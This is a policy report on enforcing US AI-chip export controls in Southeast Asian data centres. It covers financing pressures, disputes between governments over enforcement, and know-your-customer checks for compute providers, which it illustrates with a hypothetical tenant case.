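Most chips sold to Singapore companies never enter the country. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 figures, but only 1% of the chips were used there, according to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Singapore's customs officers can't inspect a server that flies from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, but its police can examine the buyer's contracts and emails. The country's prosecutions over servers rely on alleged lies to suppliers.

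On 17 November Prime Minister Lawrence Wong promised "clear and firm" action against businesses that broke Singapore's laws or used the country to get around other countries' export controls. Singapore does not itself enforce those controls, so the second part of the promise is hard to keep unless a company has also broken Singapore law. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong was more precise the next day, promising action against "those who flout our laws". Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, received a stern warning and a ban on re-entering Singapore for knowingly giving police inaccurate information.

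Wong also offered to help US officials carry out checks in Singapore, as the government had done at Megaspeed in June 2025. A week later he said the two countries were working on a mechanism to help the United States enforce its chip controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia chip investigations* (2026). The mechanism's value will depend on whether Singapore agrees to provide bank records and rental contracts, which could identify the people using servers in other countries.

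Singapore's parliament also passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026. It requires a data centre to have a licence if its computing equipment uses at least 3 megawatts of power, and a second licence at 10 megawatts. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that the licences cover energy efficiency, physical security, cybersecurity and recovery from disruptions. Operators face fines of up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore. The government is still working out the detailed conditions and could conceivably add a check on tenants, but the bill's purpose is to keep digital services running efficiently and without interruption.

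A cloud company also needs a licence if its average annual revenue from users in Singapore exceeds S$100 million. A Singapore neocloud with servers in Malaysia and customers in China could therefore fall outside the scheme.

| Measure | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's Directive No. 1/2025 | In force since 14 July 2025 | Moving chips out of or through the country |
| Malaysia's advice on the seven listed companies | Issued in November 2026 | Hosting or serving those companies |
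| Malaysia's proposed monitoring law | Under consideration | Hosting, including the number of GPUs |
| Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act | In force | Moving listed goods, or goods for weapons of mass destruction |
| Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill | Passed on 7 October 2026 | Hosting, with rules on security, resilience and energy |

None of these measures, as reported, creates a general duty to find out who uses the chips.

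### Loans on hold

On 13 November, three days before the United States announced its new rule, banking executives told Teoh that banks in Malaysia had paused about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centres there. They expected delays of up to six months while they waited for Washington to clarify its plans. They did not give the value of the paused deals, which may be much more or less than half of the total financing.

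Much investment depends on that financing. Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of data-centre and cloud projects in the first nine months of 2026, or 35.2% of all approved investment (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). In 2021 data centres accounted for only RM1.25 billion, or 0.4%. Companies may spend the approved money over several years or not at all. Approvals seem to have slowed before the US rule. Teoh gives RM95.8 billion for the first half, which would leave less than RM28 billion for the third quarter if both figures count the same kinds of project.

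People in the industry told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Some of it runs social media and online shopping, so the figure does not measure how much Chinese companies use to train AI models. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, expects projects that depend heavily on Chinese customers to struggle to get funding. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built. The manager also said that operators had reserved large amounts of electricity in anticipation of Chinese demand, so some of that capacity might not have been built even without the new rule.

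AsiaOne reports that the lenders Citigroup, ING, Natixis and United Overseas Bank want to know whether Zankore, the Indonesian neocloud backed by Nvidia, can legally bring chips into Indonesia and use them there, including for remote customers. They are also considering what would happen if the United States delayed, refused or withdrew a licence. Zankore signed its loan of up to $3.1 billion in September but has not drawn any of it.

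PaleBlueDot AI, the Silicon Valley company that earlier sought a loan for chips in Tokyo, faces similar questions about a site in South Korea. It wants to borrow about $600 million from private lenders to serve Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media platform. South Korea is not one of the five countries where most buyers now need a licence, so the main issue is remote access. At the price per chip in Aolani's plan, $600 million would buy about 8,600 B200s, which together have 26 times the computing power that the US rule allows without a licence. But the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, and a social media company has an obvious use for one, so the lenders need to find out what Xiaohongshu will run on the chips as well as who owns the company.

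Borrowers in Asia and the Pacific raised $36.9 billion for data centres between January and 2 December 2026, 45% more than in 2025. Most of that period came before the new rule, so the total is little help in predicting how much banks will lend under it.

### What lenders and landlords can ask for

A chip supplier can ask a neocloud for its customer contracts, but the neocloud has good reason to refuse, because the contracts show its prices and the supplier also sells to its competitors. The neocloud may also find another server maker that asks fewer questions. After a supplier has delivered the hardware and been paid, its main leverage is that the buyer may want to order more.

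A lender needs the same contracts to judge whether the rent will cover the loan. It can refuse to release the money until it has seen them, and require the borrower to report changes until the debt is repaid. If the rent goes into an account at the lending bank, the bank can also see who pays it. In the hard-drive case, that could have shown whether the Kuala Lumpur company or someone in China was paying the rent.

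Anti-money-laundering laws require banks to identify the people who own their customers. A bank that lends to a neocloud must therefore find out who owns the neocloud, but the requirement does not normally cover the neocloud's tenants, so the bank has to ask about them separately.

Before November 2026 a lender had little financial reason to worry about a tenant like ByteDance, which could easily afford the rent. The US licence requirement has made the location of a tenant's headquarters a credit risk. Manoj Purush, the Reed Smith lawyer, told Reuters that lenders might require proof of a licence before letting a borrower draw money for chips. He added that data-centre operators might want customers to name the end users, report any new owner or use, and support licence applications. He did not say that anyone had signed such terms.

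Banks should check customers before paying out a loan, because that is when they have the most power over the borrower. Zankore's lenders can still withdraw, and two people familiar with such loans told Reuters that banks might cancel an undrawn loan if the borrower failed to get a licence. A bank that has already lent $480 million for GPUs has less power. If it discovers a hidden Chinese customer and demands its money back, the borrower may be unable to pay, and the bank could end up with thousands of used chips. The bank may be tempted to let the rental continue, although US law can also penalise a lender that knowingly finances unlawfully supplied chips.

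An executive at a Malaysian investment bank told Teoh that once the United States opens an investigation into a company, "no lender will touch you". But lenders may not hear of an investigation for a long time, as the Megaspeed case showed. Some neoclouds also don't need a bank, because their shareholders or customers fund them.

A landlord can refuse to lease a hall or, if the contract allows it, end the lease, as DayOne has moved to do with Speedmatrix. The terms Purush describes would let the landlord learn who a neocloud tenant's customers are. The landlord would still mostly have to trust the tenant's answers, but it could check some of them by asking to see the tenant's largest contracts.

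Landlords have a financial reason to ask about their tenants. YTL Power, which runs data centres in Johor, lost RM5.5 billion, about an eighth of its market value, in the week after the Nvidia scandal broke. Investors were trying to work out how much of its business depended on Megaspeed. One analyst told Teoh that this could affect YTL's contracts and its need for replacement tenants.

### The dispute over enforcing US controls

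Malaysia and Singapore argue that their officials enforce domestic law, and neither country has adopted the US controls as such. Both also complain about a lack of evidence from Washington. Johari said on 18 November that Malaysia had received no proof of illegal re-exports and wanted names and shipping documents before acting. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Singapore had made a similar complaint about its requests for help with the server investigation. These complaints are reasonable, since police in both countries largely cannot obtain the records of American server makers.

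In effect, both governments tell companies to obey US law but leave most of the enforcement to the United States. Johari said data centres should comply with the US rules, and that Malaysia would inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements once the United States had clarified them.

Malaysia may have promised more in the trade agreement it signed with the United States in October 2025. USTR's summary, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, lists cooperation on export controls among the two countries' commitments. MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) describes Article 5.2 as a promise to cooperate on sensitive technology, subject to Malaysian law. But a blog post by Hector (2025) quotes the article as requiring Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the US". If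 that quotation is accurate, the ministry's description understates a substantial commitment. Yin's *Malaysia's Trump Tariff Deal Part II* (2025) criticises the agreement for imposing export-control obligations. Malaysia had still not ratified it in July 2026, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026).

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept US conditions on where American companies could sell chips made in Malaysia, but not similar conditions on companies from China or elsewhere (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). His answer doesn't settle whether Malaysia would help restrict Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in its data centres.

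Malaysia has a lot to lose economically by turning Chinese business away. China and Singapore were its largest foreign investors after the United States in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM38 billion each. On 6 December Anwar called the US restrictions "quite worrying" and said tens of thousands of workers could be affected, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). He was referring to the whole semiconductor industry, which employs far more people than data centres do. Malaysia and Singapore have begun working on a joint response, and Anwar wants other Southeast Asian countries to join them.

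The United States argues that a host country has little reason to look closely at a business that brings in billions of dollars. If chips disappear from a data hall in Johor, Malaysia keeps the building and the investment, while the damage is to US security. The trade penalties that BIS has threatened against countries that tolerate evasion would make those countries lose something too. Malaysia's actions are some evidence that pressure works. It introduced its permit rule during tariff talks, four months after publicly acknowledging a US request to monitor shipments, and it told data centres to avoid the seven listed companies within a day of the US listing.

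That argument is strongest for smuggling, because Malaysia controls its ports and can check what leaves them. It is much weaker for remote rental, which US law generally allowed without a licence until November 2026. The United States would have a better case for penalties if it had first given the host government the serial numbers, shipping records and company names needed to act, and that government had still done nothing.

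## Know-your-customer checks for computing power

The November 2026 rule requires data centres to find out who owns and controls their customers. Banks have had to do this for decades, but American cloud companies mostly have not, and several business groups opposed a 2024 US proposal that would have required it. A neocloud that now has to check a large customer can borrow methods from that proposal, US guidance for chip sellers, academic work and banking.

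### What cloud providers ask for

Cloud providers have no standard set of questions for checking customers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), providers that answered a US government consultation in 2021 usually required an email address and a payment method before opening an account. Those details are enough to bill someone for a few hours on one GPU, but a customer who wants hundreds of GPUs for a year normally has to negotiate with sales staff. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, suggest that providers may already make some checks at that point, if only to make sure they get paid.

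Bitdeer, a Singapore neocloud, has customer checks that kept reviewers from renting a GPU. Nanos and colleagues report that its website also claims two security credentials, SOC 2 Type I and ISO/IEC 27001:2022. Neither credential shows that a provider knows its customers. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality, and a Type I report covers only the design of those controls on a single date. ISO 27001 certification confirms that a company has a system for managing information security. Auditors for either one may test whether a provider gives accounts only to authorised people and closes them when those people leave, but they don't normally test whether it knows who owns the customer.

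Cloud contracts commonly include an export clause, in which the customer promises to obey export controls and keep prohibited users out. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) warns data centres not to take "false comfort" in such clauses, because the customer's promise doesn't outweigh other signs of a violation. The law firm adds that a customer in China may be unable to sign a contract accepting that US controls apply to it. It suggests that both sides instead promise to give each other the accurate information they need to follow any laws that might apply to them.

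*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia now requires neoclouds to list their customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data centre is late, which should leave fewer servers uninstalled. Nvidia has not published these requirements and declined to comment on them.

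Accounts differ on how Nvidia's limit on Chinese business is measured. In one account, the limit applies to the share of GPUs that a neocloud rents to Chinese firms. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes a requirement that 51% of revenue come from outside China. Under a revenue rule, a neocloud that gives a large Chinese tenant a discount could rent it 60% of its GPUs and still earn most of its revenue elsewhere. A list of customers and the capacity each one rents would show the share of GPUs going to Chinese firms, provided it named the end customers.

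### The 2024 proposal for US cloud providers

The US Commerce Department published its proposal in January 2024. It covered every American provider of infrastructure as a service, meaning rented servers and storage on which customers run their own software. It mainly aimed to stop foreign hackers from launching attacks from rented American servers and moving to new ones before investigators could identify the hackers. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

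A provider would have collected each customer's name, address, email addresses and telephone numbers, the means and source of payment, and the IP addresses used to access the account. If the customer was a company, the provider would have needed the same information about its beneficial owners. The department defined beneficial owners as people who own or control at least 25% of the company or exercise "substantial control" over it. It left out national identity numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome.

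Providers could choose how to verify foreign customers, as long as their methods gave them a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. They also had to plan for cases where verification failed. A provider could refuse the account, or monitor it more closely while trying again to verify the customer, and it had to set a point at which it would close the account. It also needed a way for honest customers to correct mistakes.

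Most of these requirements would not have applied to neoclouds in Southeast Asia. The department excluded even the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. A Singapore company would have needed its own customer identification programme if it resold an American provider's capacity, but not if it rented out its own servers. If there was evidence that a reseller had no programme, the American provider would have had 30 days to stop supplying it.

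The department expected the checks and record-keeping to take an employee an average of 20 minutes per customer and to cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year in total. The range is wide because the department did not know how many resellers the rule would cover. The low figure is based on 25 providers. The high one also includes all 1,812 American telecoms resellers, though the department said most of them probably don't resell cloud services. Twenty minutes is plausible for checking a person with a passport and a credit card, but it isn't enough to trace who owns a company through an offshore holding company.

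Comments on the Commerce Department's proposed rule closed on 29 April 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, lists the rule as not enacted, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists it as "processing consultation". In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order behind the AI-training reports, but the identity checks were based on a separate order from his first term.

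A draft bill from January 2026, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies*, takes up the idea again. It would require American providers to verify their foreign customers to find out whether certain foreign entities were training AI models in US data centres. This would address a gap in the November rule, which appears not to cover chips inside the United States.

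### Red flags for chip sellers, applied to tenants

BIS wrote its May 2025 guidance for companies that sell chips, but a neocloud can apply most of the guidance's eleven red flags to its tenants with small changes.

| Red flag for a chip seller | What a neocloud can look for |
|---|---|
| The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022 | A tenant with no history of using GPUs |
| The customer received some before then and many more since | A tenant whose orders jumped after a new restriction |
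| The only address is a home, and the order is too big for personal use | A home address on a contract for hundreds of GPUs |
| The company has little online presence, or its English website differs from the one in another language | The same, which means reading the Chinese website too |
| The installation address, headquarters or parent company is unknown | An unknown parent, or users whose workplace is unknown |
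| The recipient's business has no need for many chips, as with a freight company | A tenant or payer in an unrelated business |
| The customer's address is the same as, or close to, that of a company on a US restricted list | The same, for the payer as well |
| The end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | The same, followed by a question about where staff work |
| The buyer is in a country for which the chips need a licence | A tenant or parent in such a country |
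| The data centre can't confirm it has the power, cooling and space | A tenant without the engineers to use what it rents |
| A cloud company can't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China | A reseller that can't identify its customers |

Many honest start-ups would raise several of these flags. BIS also recommends a closer look at companies founded after October 2022, which includes a large share of AI start-ups. A provider that rejected everyone with a red flag would have few customers, so it is more useful to ask for an explanation and compare the answers. BIS suggests looking for inconsistencies, such as a telephone number from a different country than the customer's address, and treats a refusal to confirm something in writing as another possible red flag.

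The guidance's power threshold is out of date. BIS recommended extra scrutiny of data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, which is enough power for about 5,000 GPUs. The November rule's limit is 333 B200s, which need less than 0.7 megawatts. A seller that still used 10 megawatts as its cut-off could overlook a site serving Chinese companies with 15 times the rule's limit.

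Ignoring red flags has become more expensive. In July 2025 an exporter agreed to a $140 million penalty for violations that it had "reason to know" about, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis, which calls the settlement the first of its kind. Morgan Lewis advises data centres to write a "high probability" protocol, with fixed criteria for deciding when suspicions amount to knowledge. Without one, an account manager who earns commission and a cautious lawyer could reach opposite conclusions from the same customer file.

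### A scheme for the largest customers, and what banks do

Egan and Heim wanted detailed checks on only a few customers. They proposed a threshold close to the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. A provider can estimate how much computing a customer has used from its bills, because it charges by the hour for each chip. The provider would get a warning when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off any customer that reached it without having passed the checks.

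Egan and Heim's threshold is based on total operations and the November rule on operations per second, so the two would cover different customers. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so 400 of them running at 40% of that speed would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. A Chinese company renting those 400 would need a licence under the November rule from the first day, but would take nearly two years to reach Egan and Heim's threshold. A company with 300 B200s would never exceed the November limit, but would reach Egan and Heim's threshold in about two and a half years.

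Egan and Heim also list signs of a high-risk customer, such as directors who currently work with research institutes in a country of concern, logins from that country, large data transfers to or from it, or funding with no clear source. They propose that providers report these customers to the government, which could then restrict particular companies. They oppose a general ban on Chinese customers, partly because it would push those customers towards other suppliers.

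Know-your-customer checks for computing power are modeled on banking rules. US banks must identify their customers and their customers' owners, assess the risk, look harder at risky customers, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that complying with financial-crime rules cost institutions in the United States $40.7 billion in 2022. But banks have far more customers than a neocloud, which may have only a few dozen large ones.

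From 1972 to 1985, American regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements for banks, and banks largely ignored them. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, but some customers also began splitting their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, which Congress later made a crime. Egan and Heim expect some customers to split large computing projects to avoid reporting too, so providers need to recognise when one customer is using several names.

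Banks send their reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a US Treasury agency, and an international group connects 166 similar agencies. A Singapore neocloud with doubts about a tenant can contact BIS or the local police, but no agency exists to collect and compare reports about computing power. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US register of beneficial owners, due in 2024, would make shell companies less of a problem, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from it.

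### The checks in order

The hours below are rough estimates for one large tenant with a single offshore shareholder.

| Check | Evidence to ask for | Approximate cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Register extract, directors' passports, a video call | 1 hour | The company is real but acts for someone else |
| Beneficial owner and ultimate parent | Ownership chart, shareholders' agreement, office lease, payroll | 10 hours and $10,000 in legal fees | Control comes from a contract or a loan, not from shares |
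| Source of payment | Bank details, funding agreement, the payer's own registration | 3 hours | Money passes through the tenant's account from an unknown source |
| Intended use | Training plan, size of model and data, timetable | 6 hours of an engineer's time | The plan is credible but false, or changes later |
| Resale | List of users and their employers, ban on subletting without consent | 3 hours | Users share accounts, or the tenant passes on only the results |
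| Total computing power | Chip models and numbers for all related tenants | 2 hours | Related tenants have nothing visible in common, or use other providers |
| Monitoring | Logins, chip-hours, data transfers, payments | 2 hours a month | Login locations mislead, and nobody follows up alerts |
| Records | Questions, answers, decisions and reasons | 3 hours | The file holds documents but no reasoning |
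| Refusal or reporting | Contract terms for suspension, legal advice | 8 hours | The provider can't afford to lose the tenant |

The checks depend on each other, as a hypothetical application shows. Quayside Models, a Singapore company, wants to rent 400 B200s for a year from a neocloud with servers in Japan, and a Hong Kong trading company will pay. The separate licence for Malaysia and four other countries doesn't apply in Japan.

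**Identity** The register confirms that Quayside exists. The company is ten weeks old, and its address belongs to the firm that files its paperwork. The neocloud speaks to the two founders by video, checks their passports and calls the Singapore university where one of them used to work, using the number on the university's website. The checks confirm that both founders are who they claim to be, but they don't show who wants the computing power.

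**Owner and parent.** Each founder owns 40% of Quayside, and a Cayman Islands fund owns the other 20%. The Bureau of Industry and Security now expects checks on smaller and indirect holdings, so the neocloud has to check the fund too. Under the 25% test in the 2024 proposal, it could have checked only the founders unless the fund had substantial control. The fund's manager is in Hong Kong, but the shareholders' agreement gives the fund only one of three board seats and no veto over the budget, and Quayside's lease and payroll show that its staff work in Singapore. The neocloud concludes that Quayside's headquarters is in Singapore and notes the fund as a reason for extra care.

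At $3 per GPU-hour, the contract is worth about $10.5 million a year. Quayside offers half in advance, to be paid by a trading company that owns no shares in it. The founders say the money is a loan. The neocloud asks for the loan agreement and the trading company's ownership records. It also asks Quayside to pay from its Singapore bank account, so that a bank also checks the transfer. The founders send a two-page letter confirming the loan, but they don't send the agreement.

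**Intended use.** Quayside plans to train a model that reads shipping documents. In a year, 400 B200s could do about as much work as 8 million hours on an H800, nearly three times what DeepSeek reported for training its V3 model. The founders say they will run many experiments, which is a fair point because Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as its final training run. But V3 is a large general-purpose model and Quayside describes a much more modest one, so the neocloud's engineer asks for a list of planned runs.

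**Resale.** The draft contract bars Quayside from letting anyone outside the company use the GPUs without permission. Quayside's list of users has twelve names, four of whom have email addresses at a robotics company in Hangzhou. The founders say these four are contractors. This may be true, and the robotics company is not on the Entity List, but the neocloud asks what the four will do and who will receive their work.

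The order's total computing power is 14.4 million TPP, which is above the limit if the end customer is Chinese. The neocloud then searches its accounts for the payer and finds that the same Hong Kong company pays for another tenant's 100 B200s, which would bring the two tenants' total to 18 million TPP. A search for Quayside's name, directors and shareholders would have found no connection between the tenants.

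Each of these facts could have an innocent explanation, but together they make it quite likely that the computing is for a Chinese company. The neocloud shouldn't sign the full contract until it has the loan agreement. In the meantime, it offers Quayside 64 B200s for two months. With the other tenant's 100, that makes 5.9 million TPP, which is below the limit as long as its linked data centres supply little to other Chinese companies.

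**Monitoring.** Over the two months, 70% of the logins come from Hangzhou, and large files go to a storage account that Quayside had not listed. Providers can often see login locations and file transfers without looking at the files. Bitdeer, for instance, offers to charge for data traffic by use, according to Nanos and colleagues, so it has to measure the traffic anyway. Login locations can mislead, because staff travel and many companies route connections through an office in another country. The transfers are harder to explain. When the neocloud asks about them, the founders finally send the loan agreement, under which the robotics company will receive the finished model.

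The neocloud should keep a record of the questions it asked, the customer's answers and its reasons for offering a smaller trial. If investigators ask a year later, those reasons will show what the neocloud knew when it made each decision. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to keep records for two years after an account closed or was last used. Five years is a safer minimum, because US export regulations generally require that for the transactions they cover.

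**Refusal or reporting.** The agreement shows that Quayside is doing the computing for a company in Hangzhou, which settles the main question. The neocloud can refuse to supply the other 336 GPUs or apply for a licence to do so. It should also review the other tenant with the same payer. Nothing here proves that Quayside broke the law. If the founders had sent a forged agreement, the neocloud would have good reason to stop the service, take legal advice and contact the authorities. Its contract should allow it to stop the service and contact the authorities without first proving a crime.

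The trial let the founders produce the missing documents without losing the whole order. It also meant the neocloud did not yet depend on their rent.

### What a location check can add

A trusted server can check a chip's location remotely by timing its response to a message. The server sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, which proves that this particular chip responded. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the response within two milliseconds of sending the number, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A response from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds.

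The check shows only the maximum distance a chip could be from the server. A slow connection can make a chip in Johor seem much further away than it is, and a chip that is switched off doesn't respond. Johor and the Indonesian island of Batam are both so close to Singapore that a single server there might not be enough to distinguish between them, although using several servers in different places could narrow down the chip's location. The seller also needs a complete list of the chips it delivered.

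Regular checks of this kind could have helped in the cases where officials suspected that servers had been moved. But like a visit to the data hall, they provide no information about the users. In the invented case, the checks would have shown all 64 of Quayside's GPUs in Japan, while most of the people using them were in Hangzhou.

### Objections

Privacy groups objected to the amount of information that providers would hold. The digital-rights organisation CDT (2024) warned that this would attract hackers to cloud companies. It also argued that the 2024 proposal would give the government customer records without the subpoena, court order or warrant that US law requires. The hacking risk is manageable if only large customers have to send passports and ownership records, and if few employees can open the files. Government access without a legal order is a more serious problem. A company's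 ownership is less private than a person's messages, but login records show where individuals work and when. A provider can keep these records itself and hand them over when the authorities have a proper legal order. That would slow some investigations but preserve the protection that CDT wanted.

Business groups focused on the checks' cost and effectiveness. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called them costly, burdensome for small businesses and ineffective against large-scale abuse. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the aim of keeping malicious foreign users off American clouds but expected the proposed measures to be ineffective. Both had a good case against checking everyone who rents a small server, because a hacker needs little computing power and can replace a lost account within minutes.

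Few companies need to rent hundreds of B200s, and few providers have that many to spare. The estimates in the table for the customer check add up to 60 hours of work in the first year. At an assumed $100 an hour, that costs $6,000, or $16,000 with legal fees, about 0.15% of Quayside's annual rent. The same check on someone who rents one GPU for a weekend would cost about a hundred times the rent. A provider can reasonably ask small customers for only a name, a payment method and a contact address, as long as it can search those details for links between accounts.

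The trade association i2Coalition (2024) argued more persuasively, on behalf of small providers, that the proposal gave too little guidance on what an adequate "risk-based" programme would contain and ignored the limits on the customer information that providers can get. A large cloud company can pay lawyers to decide when it has asked enough questions, but a neocloud with thirty employees may have to guess. The November rule's call for "robust due diligence" leaves it with much the same problem. BIS could help by publishing a list of documents that it would normally accept, with a few worked examples. That would also make it easier to punish companies that make no effort.

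Customers can also switch to a provider that asks for less information. Respondents to the 2021 consultation raised this concern about American clouds, and Egan and Heim accept that US rules alone could drive some customers abroad. The November rule reduces the risk because it also applies to American chips in data centres in other countries. Nvidia's demand for customer lists could reduce it too, if Nvidia enforces the demand evenly. But a neocloud that turns Quayside away has no simple way to warn its competitors, and Quayside could present the same documents to another provider the next day.

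Providers could share information about doubtful applicants, though competition law may limit what they can tell each other. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies compare encrypted customer lists and learn only which names appear on both. Comparing payers as well as tenants would be more useful, since Quayside's only visible link to the other tenant was the company that paid its rent. A match should lead to more questions rather than automatic refusal, because a bank or investor may legitimately fund several unrelated start-ups.

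Providers often can't see what their customers are running, which is the hardest limit on these checks. Some offer "confidential computing", which encrypts data even while the chip is processing it, so that the provider can't read it. Egan and Heim think that chip-hours, the way the GPUs are connected and perhaps the pattern of network traffic can still help distinguish training a model from using one. That has become harder since 2023, because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems many times and rewarding its best answers, which uses computing power in much the same way as answering users' requests.

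Better monitoring of workloads would help show, for example, whether a cluster rented for TikTok's recommendations is training a language model, but it would do less to identify the end customer. Quayside's provider could have watched every step of the training run and still not known that a company in Hangzhou was going to receive the model. The provider learned that from the loan agreement, after asking for it twice.
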